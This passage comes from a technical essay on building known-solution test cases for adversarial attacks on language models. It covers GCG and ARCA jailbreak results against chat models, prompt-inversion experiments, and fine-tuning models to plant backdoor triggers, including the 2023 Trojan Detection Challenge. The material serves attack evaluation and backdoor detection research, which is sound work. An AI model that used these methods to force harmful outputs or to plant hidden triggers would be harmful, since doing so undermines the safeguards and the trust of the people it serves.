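If Carlini and colleagues kept Jones and colleagues' settings, the attacks had far fewer runs than the million that brute force used to find each solution. ARCA would have had 3,200 runs per free token, or 6,400 for a two-token case. With one solution per million inputs, and assuming the four prompt lengths (2, 5, 10 and 20 tokens) are equally common, random guessing with the same number of runs would solve about 2.9% of the cases at the original length, while ARCA solved 11.1%, nearly four times as many.

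ARCA's number of runs grows with the length of the prompt, because each sweep visits every position. If solutions are equally common among the longer inputs, guessing with the same number of runs would solve about 5.7%, 13% and 24% of cases with two, five and ten times the tokens. ARCA solved 14.6%, 25.8% and 30.6%. It would therefore go from solving almost four times as many cases as guessing at the original length to about a quarter more with ten times the tokens, and much of its improvement with longer prompts could come from the extra runs. ARCA's lead would be smaller if Carlini and colleagues gave it more computation than this, because guessing with the same computation would solve more cases, and larger if they gave it less.

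By contrast, GBDA's 3.1% would be about 20 times the chance rate, since 1,600 random guesses would succeed only about 0.16% of the time. Its number of runs also doesn't grow with prompt length. Its low scores may be partly due to stopping early, although Zou and colleagues later gave it 8,000 runs per string (500 steps with 16 copies) and it still produced none of their harmful strings on either chat model.

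These estimates use another paper's settings, so they can't settle how good ARCA is, but they show why the 11.1% is hard to interpret without knowing the search budget. The score supports the narrow claim Carlini and colleagues needed, that ARCA and GBDA as they ran them could not distinguish a robust model from a vulnerable one. It doesn't show that either algorithm would keep missing these solutions if it ran for longer.

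### The conjecture and what GCG showed

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack may be able to make an aligned language model produce harmful output. Their reasons included the success of their image attacks and the failure of existing text attacks to find solutions that are known to exist. The second reason removes an objection to the conjecture but isn't positive evidence for it, because an attack that misses existing solutions would also fail if there were none.

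Within weeks, Zou and colleagues published GCG, with Carlini and his co-author Milad Nasr among the authors. GCG made Vicuna produce 88 harmful strings word for word, which strongly supported the conjecture. The strings averaged 16 tokens, far longer than the targets of one to three tokens on which ARCA had mostly failed. GCG's 20 tokens made up the whole user message and were followed by the standard chat markers, so GCG was also controlling output that did not come directly after its tokens. When any reply that attempted the harmful request counted as a success, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna and 56% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of its prompts also worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect. By trying several prompts per request, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 2.1% of those to Claude 2.

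The new algorithm accounts for only part of this progress. AutoPrompt already existed when Carlini and colleagues ran their tests, but they left out attacks of its kind because ARCA generally beats them. Yet in Zou and colleagues' experiments, AutoPrompt, with the same 256,000 runs as GCG, made Vicuna produce 25% of the harmful strings and attempt 95% of the harmful requests. For the requests, it also had an easier target, an opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but more runs and an easier target may have mattered nearly as much as a better search in getting Vicuna to comply.

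Carlini and colleagues asked that future attacks at least pass their tests before anyone considers them reliable. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the eight sets with GCG or any later attack. Zou and colleagues measured GCG on harmful strings and requests for which nobody had found a solution beforehand, so its 12 failures on Vicuna are as ambiguous as ARCA's were. Other researchers have since run both ARCA and GCG on cases with known solutions, but they built those cases by sampling prompts rather than by brute force.

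## Sampling a prompt and using its continuation as the target

Brute force takes a lot of compute because the builder starts from the surrounding text and has to search for an unusual output. The builder can avoid that search by sampling a prompt first and using the model's continuation as the target. The prompt is then a known solution, because the model produced the target from it.

### The recipe

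1. Choose a model, the fixed text A and B, and the set S of allowed inputs, for instance all sequences of ten tokens.
2. Draw a prompt x from S, either by picking tokens at random or by taking a piece of real text.
3. Run the model on A‖x‖B with greedy decoding and record the first m tokens of its continuation. These are the target y.
4. Put x where the attack cannot read it, and give the attack the model, A, B, S and y.
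5. Run the model on whatever input the attack returns. The attack passes if the continuation begins with y.

Building a case by sampling a prompt takes one run of the model, in which it generates m tokens. In the 2023 tests, by contrast, brute force took up to a million runs to examine one piece of text, which could then turn out to be unsuitable.

The method therefore works on any model that the attack can handle. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars and colleagues built cases this way for models of up to 3 billion parameters. On the largest, their attack could take 24.7 minutes on a single prompt, so the time needed to build the case was negligible by comparison.

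In exchange, the builder loses control over the target. If x is a random member of S, the probability of getting the target t is its prevalence π(t). Sampling therefore favours common outputs, whereas brute force lets the builder pick the rarest output seen. The builder also can't tell from a single run how common the target is.

### Exact recovery and alternative solutions

The builder has to decide whether the attack must find x itself or may return any input that works. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars and colleagues define both versions of the task. They imagine a user who publishes an insult and claims that a company's model wrote it, without revealing the prompt. The company wants to reconstruct the prompt or show that there is none. Their two definitions are:

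- Exact inversion: given a pair x, y with y = f(x), reconstruct x from the model f and the output y alone.
- Weak inversion: given the same pair, find any input x′ such that P(y | x′) ≥ P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the model's probability of writing y after x.

Exact inversion, also called exact recovery, is often hopeless with short targets because too many prompts lead to the same output. GPT-2 has 50,257^10 possible ten-token prompts but only 50,257^3 possible three-token outputs, so there are about 8 × 10^32 times as many prompts as outputs.

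That ratio is an average, so some outputs could still have very few prompts, but only a small share of prompts can lead to such outputs. Call an output rare if fewer than K prompts produce it. There are at most 50,257^3 outputs, so fewer than K × 50,257^3 prompts produce rare ones. For K = 10^30, that is less than about one in 800 ten-token prompts. Every other prompt shares its three-token output with at least 10^30 − 1 others, and the output doesn't show which prompt was the original.

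Once the target is as long as the prompt, counting no longer guarantees that some prompts share an output, though they still may. Counting also doesn't show how easy alternative prompts are to find. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) offer some evidence on this for one-token targets in *What's the Magic Word?*. They searched for sequences of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, made a chosen token the model's top choice. They succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model already considered most likely. Since a search can miss prompts that work, the true share of reachable tokens may be higher.

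Skapars and colleagues define weak inversion for a deterministic model as an easier goal that might stand in for exact inversion during a search. Because it compares probabilities rather than outputs, it isn't equivalent to finding another prompt that produces the target under greedy decoding. Suppose the original prompt gives the two tokens of a target probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, each the highest at its position, so P(y | x) = 0.16. A second prompt gives them 0.9 and 0.3, but gives another token 0.5 at the second position. The product, 0.27, satisfies the weak criterion, but greedy decoding would choose the other token. A third prompt gives them 0.3 and 0.3, each the highest at its position, so it produces the target greedily but fails the weak criterion because the product is only 0.09.

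The weak criterion can also be very easy to meet. Skapars and colleagues took 30 short prompts and their replies from a public collection of chatbot conversations and ran a genetic algorithm on them, which keeps a population of candidate prompts, makes random edits and retains the best. When the population started as random tokens, 13% of cases met the criterion before the search and 31% after 200 minutes. When it started as copies of the target, 86% met it before the search and 99% afterwards. Exact recovery was 0% in every setting.

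Copying works because a language model often repeats text it has just read. The criterion was probably also easy to meet, since the replies came from a collection of conversations and only had to have a non-zero probability under the model being attacked. If the original prompt makes a reply very unlikely, many other inputs will make it at least as likely. A score of 99% therefore doesn't show that the search can find inputs that make a model produce the target reliably.

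For sampled outputs, *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) uses a stricter comparison, treating two prompts as equivalent if the model gives similar probabilities to whole texts after each of them. It measures the difference between an original prompt x and another prompt x′ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log P(y | x) − log P(y | x′) over texts y that the model writes after x. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts lead to the same distribution of texts. The optimised prompts look garbled, but they came closer to the originals on this measure than prompts that GPT-4 wrote after seeing 100 texts generated from the original prompt.

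Under greedy decoding, a test of whether an attack can find working inputs doesn't need such a measure and can accept every input that produces the target. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines prompt inversion as recovering any prompt whose output is close enough to the target.

### Ten thousand random prompts

The largest published experiment of this kind is in *GPT, But Backwards*. Skapars and colleagues drew 1,000 random prompts of each length from one to ten tokens. Their main model was TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the same size as GPT-2's. For each prompt, they gave the attacks either all 50,257 logits for the first output token or the text of the first 25 output tokens.

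The paper's own attack is SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam). Like GBDA, it keeps a table with a score for every token at every position and feeds the model a weighted blend of tokens. It adds no random noise and uses a softmax temperature of 0.05, which puts most of the weight on a few tokens. It updates the table with Adam, a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients. After each step it multiplies the table by 0.9 to shrink the scores towards zero, then checks whether the highest-scoring real tokens solve the problem. It clears Adam's running averages every 50 steps and restarts from a new random table every 1,500. Exact recovery from logits fell from 79.5% to 20.0% without the shrinking, and to 44.2% without the resets.

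When only the text is available, SODA replaces the token-forcing loss with a sum over the target tokens. Each term is the highest probability the model gives any token at that position minus the probability it gives the target token. The sum is zero exactly when every target token is a top choice, which is the condition for greedy decoding to produce the target.

Skapars and colleagues compared SODA with GCG, ARCA, PEZ, PIA and a separate language model fine-tuned on 400,000 examples to guess a prompt from its output. PEZ and PIA search over embeddings and convert the result to real tokens. GCG and ARCA each had about 490,000 model runs per prompt, so that their longest running time would be similar to SODA's. The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered token for token.

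| Method | Full logits of one output token | Text of 25 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained inversion model | 3.9% | 0.5% |

The paper doesn't include a blind search for comparison. A tenth of the prompts have only one token, so trying all 50,257 tokens would recover all of these prompts from the logits, using about a tenth of the runs that GCG and ARCA had. The remaining runs would add almost nothing, since they cover less than 0.02% of the two-token prompts. The blind search would score 10.0%, about the same as ARCA and slightly less than GCG. On the text-only task it would probably beat all six methods, because it would find a working input for every one-token prompt, and in most cases that input would be the original.

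This is weak evidence of how well GCG and ARCA find jailbreaks, because they were designed to make a model produce chosen text, while the logit test requires matching 50,257 numbers as closely as possible. It does show how much an average over lengths can hide, since the paper doesn't break down their scores by length.

It does so for SODA, with logits, on five models:

| Model | Vocabulary | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
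|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 95.9% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 (85M) | 50,257 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 76.2% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 50,257 | 100.0% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | 151,936 | 96.2% | 87.2% | 35.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (3B) | 151,936 | 99.6% | 74.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Exact recovery falls from nearly certain to nearly impossible within a few tokens. The two GPT-2 models have almost the same results, although one is about 18 times larger. Both Qwen models, which have three times the vocabulary, are harder at every length from four tokens up. The attacks ran for the same number of iterations on every model, so those on larger models used more computation. On this evidence, a test case built on a large model isn't necessarily harder than one built on a small model with the same vocabulary.

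SODA would look nearly perfect on a test with only one- to three-token prompts and useless on one with only ten-token prompts. The useful prompts are between these lengths, where some attacks pass and others fail.

Skapars and colleagues also tried prompts taken from real text. With logits, SODA did better on these than on random prompts, recovering 87.6% of those from Reddit comments and 95.7% of those from children's stories like the ones the model was trained on. They suggest that the logits contain more information about prompts that resemble the training data. Adding a penalty for unnatural prompts to the loss made little difference, raising the score to 98.1% on stories and lowering it to 75.3% on random prompts.

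Using natural prompts instead of random ones makes an even bigger difference for a method that can learn what people tend to write. From text alone, the trained inversion model recovered 0.5% of random prompts after training on random prompts, and 29.4% of story prompts after training on stories. It can score well on natural prompts by guessing plausible sentences, but that would not help it find the strings of unrelated tokens that discrete attacks typically return. Random prompts are therefore better for testing a search, and natural ones for estimating how much of a real user's text an eavesdropper could reconstruct.

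### How many solutions exact recovery misses

The scores in *GPT, But Backwards* count only exact recoveries. For SODA, the appendix also gives the share D of the search's apparent successes in which it had found a different prompt. This can be combined with the exact recovery rate E in the main text, because both figures cover random prompts of up to three tokens and searches of 1,000 iterations. SODA found some working input in E / (1 − D) of the cases.

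| Target tokens (text only) | Exact recovery | Successes that were a different prompt | Any working input (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 98.2% | about 39% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 95.5% | about 42% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 92.0% | about 39% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 78.6% | about 27% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 48.8% | about 18% |
| 25 | 14.8% | 15.0% | about 17% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 0.0% | about 17% |

With one-token targets, exact recovery understates SODA's success by a factor of more than fifty. As targets get longer, the two measures move in opposite directions. Exact recovery improves because a longer target identifies the original prompt more precisely, but finding any input that produces the whole target becomes harder because fewer such inputs exist. Someone who looked only at exact recovery would wrongly conclude that longer targets make the attack easier.

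The last column also shows how often SODA misses solutions. Even with one-token targets, which usually have a great many solutions, it found none in about 60% of cases. With 50-token targets it solved 16.5% of 3,000 prompts, or about 495. Even if all of those were among the 1,000 one-token prompts, SODA missed at least half of the cases that trying every token in the vocabulary would have solved. A thousand iterations is few, however, and takes far fewer model runs than trying 50,257 tokens.

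The text-only results are somewhat inconsistent. SODA recovered 14.8% of 3,000 short prompts, or about 444, from 25 output tokens. In the comparison with the other attacks, it recovered 3.6% of 10,000 prompts, or 360, although these included prompts of the same short lengths and the search could run for a hundred times as many iterations. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its text-only rates are best taken as approximate. It also doesn't count alternative solutions for GCG or ARCA, so their 1.7% and 1.6% on text are minimum estimates of how often they found a working input.

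With full logits, none of SODA's successes was a different prompt. This is consistent with *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), in which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues argue that different prompts lead to different hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes before its logits. Their algorithm, SipIt, exactly recovered every 20-token prompt they tried from GPT-2's hidden states. Skapars and colleagues found that much less information can be enough, since none of SODA's successes was a different prompt even when it had only the logit of the chosen token at each of two output positions. Exact recovery is a fair score for a test like this, which has one right answer, but an attacker who wants a particular text doesn't have logits to match.

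Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, object to exact recovery because it counts working prompts as failures. They run the model greedily on the prompt an attack returns and measure how much of the target appears, in order, in the output. They also measure how many tokens the prompt and the target share, to check that the attack hasn't written an instruction to repeat the target. The overlap was well below 20% for every method. In their tests, SODA stopped improving after about 200 steps, and GBDA did barely better than the weakest method they tried. Their own attack, given 80 tokens and 2,048 steps, came close to reproducing every target.

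But their targets had no known solution. They built each 20-token target one token at a time, starting from an empty text and choosing at each step a token of roughly a chosen rank, from the most likely to about the 21st most likely. Their attack found 80-token prompts for many of these targets, so those targets do have solutions of that length. All the methods did worse with ten-token prompts, and it is unclear whether the searches failed or no solution existed. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, at most one 20-token string in 10^47 is the continuation of some ten-token prompt, so many of the targets may have been impossible.

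The builder can get both advantages by sampling a prompt, taking its greedy continuation as the target, and accepting every input that produces it. The rate at which the search recovers the exact sampled prompt is then worth reporting separately.

### Targets that many prompts produce

A sampled target may be very easy to hit. Suppose that half of all random prompts make a model start a new line, and the other half lead to 10,000 other tokens, each equally often. Half the test cases will then have a line break as their target. An attacker who tries 100 random prompts will solve practically all of those cases and about 0.5% of the others, for a total score of just over 50%. In general, n random guesses solve a share of

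Σ π(t) [1 − (1 − π(t))^n]

of sampled cases, where the sum runs over all possible targets. The first factor is the chance of drawing the target and the second is the chance of hitting it.

A builder who samples 10,000 prompts of the same length can remove the most common targets without any extra runs by dropping every target that appears more than once. A target that one prompt in a thousand produces would turn up about ten times and would almost certainly be dropped. One that a prompt in ten thousand produces has about a 37% chance of being kept. The remaining targets may still be far more common than the one-in-a-million outputs of the 2023 tests, and confirming that a target is that rare takes millions of runs. A safeguard that takes fewer runs is to try random guessing with the same budget as the attack and report both scores.

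Long targets can also be easy because they are repetitive. Under greedy decoding, models, especially small ones, often get stuck repeating the same phrase. A 25-token target that consists of a five-token phrase repeated five times may be no harder than the phrase itself, because the model will keep repeating it once it has started. To check for this, the builder can run the model on the first few target tokens without the prompt. If it completes the rest of the target, the attack only needs to produce those first tokens, and the case belongs with the short targets.

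Copying the target into the prompt can cause similar trouble if the attacker's input is allowed to be longer than the target, as the genetic algorithm's results suggest. Sampled cases with short prompts and long outputs avoid this, because a prompt shorter than its target cannot contain all of it.

### Tokens that change when decoded and re-encoded

A prompt made of random tokens may change when it is decoded to text and tokenized again, a problem that real text mostly avoids. Different token sequences can spell the same text, but a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, returns only one of them. For example, if a random prompt contains the tokens "un" and "happy", the tokenizer may turn the decoded text "unhappy" into a single token or split it elsewhere. Some GPT-2 tokens are only fragments of characters and don't correspond to readable text by themselves.

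Suhail and colleagues had a related difficulty when they trained a model to write text backwards. Reversing the letters or words of a text can change its set of tokens, so they tokenized the text first and then reversed the order of the tokens.

If an attack passes tokens directly to the model, the original prompt works as recorded. If it has to send text, as it would to a commercial chatbot, the model may receive a different token sequence and answer differently, so the test case is no longer guaranteed to have a solution. Likewise, an attack may find a token sequence that passes the test but that nobody could produce by typing.

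The check is fast and doesn't require running a model. The builder decodes the complete input A‖x‖B to text, encodes it again and discards x if the tokens differ. The check has to cover the complete input because the last token of x can merge with the first token of B. The attack's answer should go through the same check, and S should contain only sequences that pass it, so that the same rules apply to the attack and the known solution. A test that works entirely in tokens can skip the check, but its results then apply only to attackers who can feed tokens to the model.

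The method that guesses prompts with a separate language model has this problem too. In *GPT, But Backwards*, that model is a version of Google's T5, which has its own vocabulary, so its guesses have to be converted to text and then to the tokens of the model under attack. It can't recover a random prompt whose tokens change when they are converted to text and back, which may explain a little of its low score on random prompts. The paper doesn't report how many of its prompts would stay the same.

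The builder also has to decide whether the target is a string or a sequence of tokens. An input that makes the model produce the right text with different tokens passes a string comparison but fails a token comparison.

### Outputs that vary with the hardware

In principle, greedy decoding always gives the same continuation, but in practice it may not, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. This can change which of two tokens with almost equal logits ranks higher. The texts then diverge, since each new token depends on the ones before it.

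In a test by the company Thinking Machines, 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different completions under greedy decoding, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). Thinking Machines' 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), says the main reason is that the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, varies with the load. The batch size affects how the hardware groups its calculations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also lists the number and version of the graphics processors as causes.

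This affects attacks because they run many candidates at once. GCG evaluates 512 candidates per step, and an input that works in that batch might fail when run alone. Likewise, a known solution recorded at one numerical precision might not work at another, leaving the test case without a known solution.

A shorter target reduces the risk. In the Qwen experiment, the completions first differed at around the 103rd token, so they would all have matched on a 25-token target. But that experiment used only one prompt, and a model may be less certain about what follows a random string of tokens.

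The builder can measure how close each case is to a tie. Write zᵢ(v) for the logit of token v at position i of the output. The margin of a case is

min over i of [ zᵢ(yᵢ) − max over v ≠ yᵢ of zᵢ(v) ]

which is the smallest lead that any target token has over its nearest rival. To find out how large the margin should be, the builder can run some of the prompts alone and in large batches, on each kind of hardware that the test will use, and note by how much the differences between logits change. Cases whose margin is only a few times larger than that should go. The builder should then run each remaining prompt once more under the conditions in which the attack will work.

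Another option is to remove the variation itself. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affects them, and all 1,000 completions came out identical. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version and 34.35% on average for LMSYS's own. For a test on a single machine, it may be enough to keep the batch size fixed and confirm each result with a separate run.

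The confirming run should generate text and compare it with the target, because a low loss doesn't guarantee a match. SODA stops when its loss is within a small tolerance of zero. On the text-only task, a prompt could meet that condition while another token scores slightly higher than the target token, and greedy decoding would then choose the wrong token.

Tests that supply internal information tolerate more numerical error. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token prompts from GPT-2's hidden states, then ran the model on the reconstructed tokens and compared the states. The total error was about 10^-11 for correct reconstructions and roughly ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong ones. Rounding errors are too small to close this gap, so a single threshold separates right answers from wrong ones. Greedy text has no such gap,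 because one token's lead over another can be arbitrarily small.

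## Fine-tuning a model so that a chosen string triggers a chosen output

The third method is to choose an input and an output, then fine-tune the model until that input produces that output. Brute force and sampling leave the model unchanged, so the builder can only use pairs that the model already produces. Fine-tuning gives the builder full control over the target, but the attack then runs on a model that differs from the original.

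### The test for image classifiers

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues developed this approach for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They wanted to check published evaluations in which researchers concluded that a defence works because their attack found few altered images that fool the defended classifier. Their test changes the classifier just enough to guarantee that such an image exists, then repeats the original attack.

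Most image classifiers consist of many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer that turns the features into a label. The test replaces only the last layer. For a picture x and a largest permitted change ε, it works as follows:

1. Make a set of copies of x with small random changes, all clearly below ε, and add x itself.
2. Make a second set of copies with changes of exactly ε.
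3. Compute the features of every copy with the defended classifier.
4. Train a new last layer to tell the two sets apart, and scale its weights so that its outputs cover the same range as those of the old one.
5. Check that the new classifier labels every copy correctly. If it doesn't, skip this picture.
6. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from x.
7. Try random changes to x as well, about as many as the attack's number of queries to the classifier.

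Each copy in the second set is a known solution, because it lies within the permitted change and gets a different label from x. Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of pictures. The original attacks on 11 of the 13 defences fell below that rate, and other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences with stronger attacks.

Nobody had yet broken the other two. The developers of one had reported that it classified 60.15% of pictures correctly under attack, but their attack solved only 4% of the test cases. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that some of the classifier's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. When they froze these statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack solved every test case and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

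The other defence had a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, and the original attack ignored it. The test for such defences has two versions. In one, the attack has to find a picture that the detector accepts, and in the other, a picture that it rejects. The second version is needed because the detector may rarely reject anything in the altered task, so an attack that ignores it could pass the first version by luck. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

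Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move pictures away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this error because the altered classifier makes no mistakes on the unaltered picture. In the other, random changes alone solved more than 75% of the cases, so the test was too easy to distinguish good attacks from bad ones. Stronger attacks had also broken four defences while still failing the test. An attack that fails the test misses some solutions, but the solutions it finds are still valid.

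The builder can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the copies in the second set, which leaves fewer solutions. For one defence, this lowered the scores of random changes and of two weaker attacks, while the strongest attack stayed at 100%. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack solves nearly every case. Almost any attack would pass if the test were easy enough, so the evidence that an attack works is how far it beats random changes on that version.

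### Planting a trigger in a language model

For a language model, the builder plants a trigger, a string that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer with a chosen output:

1. Choose a trigger s* from the allowed inputs and a target t, and check that the original model doesn't already produce t from s*.
2. Fine-tune the model on the pair, which lowers the token-forcing loss of t given s*.
3. Include ordinary text in the training data, so that the model keeps its other abilities and doesn't start producing t everywhere.
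4. Include near-misses, such as the trigger with one word replaced, its words in another order, or other strings in the same style. Train the model to continue these as the original would.
5. Run the finished model on the trigger with greedy decoding and confirm that it produces t.
6. Compare it with the original on ordinary text and near-misses that were not in the training data.

One way to combine steps 2 to 4 is to minimise

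J = − Σ log p(t | s*) + λ Σ KL( p₀(· | x) ‖ p(· | x) )

where p is the model in training and p₀ is the original. The first sum runs over all trigger and target pairs and the second over ordinary texts and near-misses x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two models' probabilities, and λ sets how strongly the training penalises side effects.

Near-misses matter because the first sum alone doesn't require the model to learn the whole trigger. If the trigger is five unrelated words, the model can lower its loss just as well by reacting to the first two, or to any list of unrelated words. The target would then have high prevalence, and an attack could find a solution without much searching.

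Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, whereas the image test changes only the last layer. Step 6 shows whether the outputs have changed, but a discrete attack also relies on gradients, which can change a lot even if the model's ordinary outputs hardly do. A useful control is to run the attack on the original model with the same targets. If it succeeds about as often there, its success doesn't depend on the planted trigger.

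### The models of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, produced a well-documented set of such models. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a trigger. The organisers fine-tuned two open Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, each on 1,000 pairs of a trigger and a target output, with ten triggers for each of 100 targets (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*).

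The targets are malicious strings such as harmful commands and abusive messages. In one example from *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), the trigger is "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." and the target is a Linux command that weakens the computer's security. Other triggers are lists of unrelated words or strings of random characters.

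In test-case notation, A and B are empty, S contains all strings of 5 to 50 tokens, and each target has ten known solutions. Contestants received the fine-tuned model, the original model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to submit 20 strings for each of the other 80 targets.

The organisers scored the submissions in two ways. The first score, recall, measures how closely the submitted strings resemble the planted triggers. If Y is the set of ten triggers for a target and X is the set of 20 submitted strings, then

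recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y ∈ Y} max_{x ∈ X} BLEU(x, y)

averaged over the targets. BLEU, a measure from research on machine translation, rises with the number of words and short phrases that two texts share, and identical texts score 1. Because the formula looks up the best match for each trigger, wrong guesses cost nothing.

The second score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures whether the submitted strings work. The evaluation program runs the model greedily on each string, cuts the output to the length of the target and computes the BLEU score between the two. When the contest opened, Mantas Mazeika, one of the organisers, announced that BLEU had replaced an exact comparison. A string that makes the model write most of a command therefore raises REASR even if the command wouldn't run. A contestant's final score was the average of recall and REASR.

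Contestants could use one A100 GPU for two days on the smaller model or four days on the larger one. Two days for 1,600 strings is 108 seconds per string. Straznickas and colleagues report that GCG took an average of 120 seconds to force an output with its published settings and 17 seconds after tuning. If those times apply to the challenge's targets, GCG would have slightly exceeded the two-day limit with its published settings and finished in under eight hours after tuning.

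Straznickas and colleagues call the organisers' procedure for planting the triggers unknown, but say that the organisers used a form of adversarial training (training the model to resist attacks) to stop methods such as GCG from finding triggers easily. The second of the two rounds used new triggers, targets and models. Mazeika (2023) wrote in *TDC 2023 Update* that the organisers had trained the second set of models "to have fewer negative examples", so REASR might fall. He probably meant that fewer unplanted strings would produce the targets, which would explain a lower REASR.

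In December 2023, Mazeika announced the release of the held-out triggers and the models, along with code for scoring attacks locally. Anyone can now use them as test cases, but someone who developed an attack after that date could have tuned it on the released triggers.

### Strings that nobody planted

Maloyan and colleagues list the scores of several attacks, including those already described and UAT (Universal Adversarial Triggers), an older attack that uses gradients to choose token swaps. The last row comes from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), whose author also took part in the contest.

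| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, published code | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, best contest entry | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences in the style of the released triggers | 0.14 | not given |

The best contest entry made the model produce nearly every target, but its recall of the planted triggers was hardly better than that of random sentences. Random sentences score 0.14 because they share some words with the triggers by chance. Straznickas and colleagues say that their own strings produced every target and that no contestant identified the planted triggers. The contestants had found alternative solutions, which are strings that produce the target although nobody trained the model to respond to them.

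Such strings aren't surprising. In the Vicuna experiments, where nobody had planted a trigger, GCG had already found inputs that produced most of the harmful target strings. The challenge also allowed inputs of up to 50 tokens, which gives a search many strings to try. Fine-tuning may create more of them, because a model trained on a target thousands of times probably also gives it a higher probability after many other inputs. The 2026 study's author suggests that the gap between REASR and recall grows with the number of parameters, but leaves the idea to future research.

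Contestants tried to steer their searches towards the planted triggers. Code in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* penalises strings that would also produce other planted targets. This could in principle help to identify a planted trigger, which should produce only its own target. Maloyan et al. and Straznickas et al. also changed their loss functions to favour the planted triggers, but none of their versions worked.

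### What an unplanted string is worth

If the test is meant to measure how strong an attack is, any string that triggers the chosen output should get full credit, even if it wasn't planted. An attacker who wants a model to output a harmful command doesn't care where the string came from.

In the table, the published GCG code scored 0.068 and a tuned GCG scored 0.987 on models in which every target had at least ten solutions. Someone who had run only the published code might have concluded that the models were hard to attack, much like the evaluators whose image attack solved 4% of its test cases. But Maloyan and colleagues don't say how many steps each run had, so we can't tell from the table whether ARCA is better than GCG with its published settings.

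Some of the improvement came from a better loss function. Because an attack can lower the token-forcing loss a lot and still fail on a single token, Straznickas and colleagues concentrated on the least likely token. If ℓᵢ is the negative log-probability of the i-th of n target tokens, they minimised

(1/ω) log [ (1/n) Σ exp(ω ℓᵢ) ]

which is close to the average of the ℓᵢ when ω is small and close to the largest of them when ω is large. They say that this change dramatically improved GCG's performance at forcing greedy outputs.

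If the purpose is to recover the trigger, a search should get no credit for finding a string that wasn't planted. Someone who suspects a backdoor wants to know which input sets it off, perhaps to block it, to search old logs for it or to find out who planted it. Another string that happens to produce the same output helps with none of this, and it doesn't show that there is a backdoor, since ordinary models also have such strings.

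A recovery score should therefore be compared with the score from guessing. If random sentences are scaled to 0 and perfect recovery to 1, the best recall in the table is (0.167 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14), or about 0.03. Even that may be luck, because Maloyan and colleagues give a range of 0.14 to 0.17 for random sentences. Counting exact recoveries would be simpler, because random guesses would almost never match exactly.

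The builder of a test can compare a string directly with the planted trigger, but an auditor doesn't know the trigger. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, propose a separate verification stage to address this. Their method narrows the vocabulary, searches for candidate triggers using the model's logits, and then tests each candidate with prompts that keep the meaning the same and with special perturbations, to separate real triggers from other strings that behave like them. They consider this stage critical and describe their results on two collections of models with planted triggers as promising.

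Real audits would also be harder than the contest. Straznickas and colleagues point out that an auditor who receives a model from a competent attacker would probably not have the list of targets, some of the triggers, or the original model. A perfect score on the challenge models would show that a method can find triggers when it has all three.

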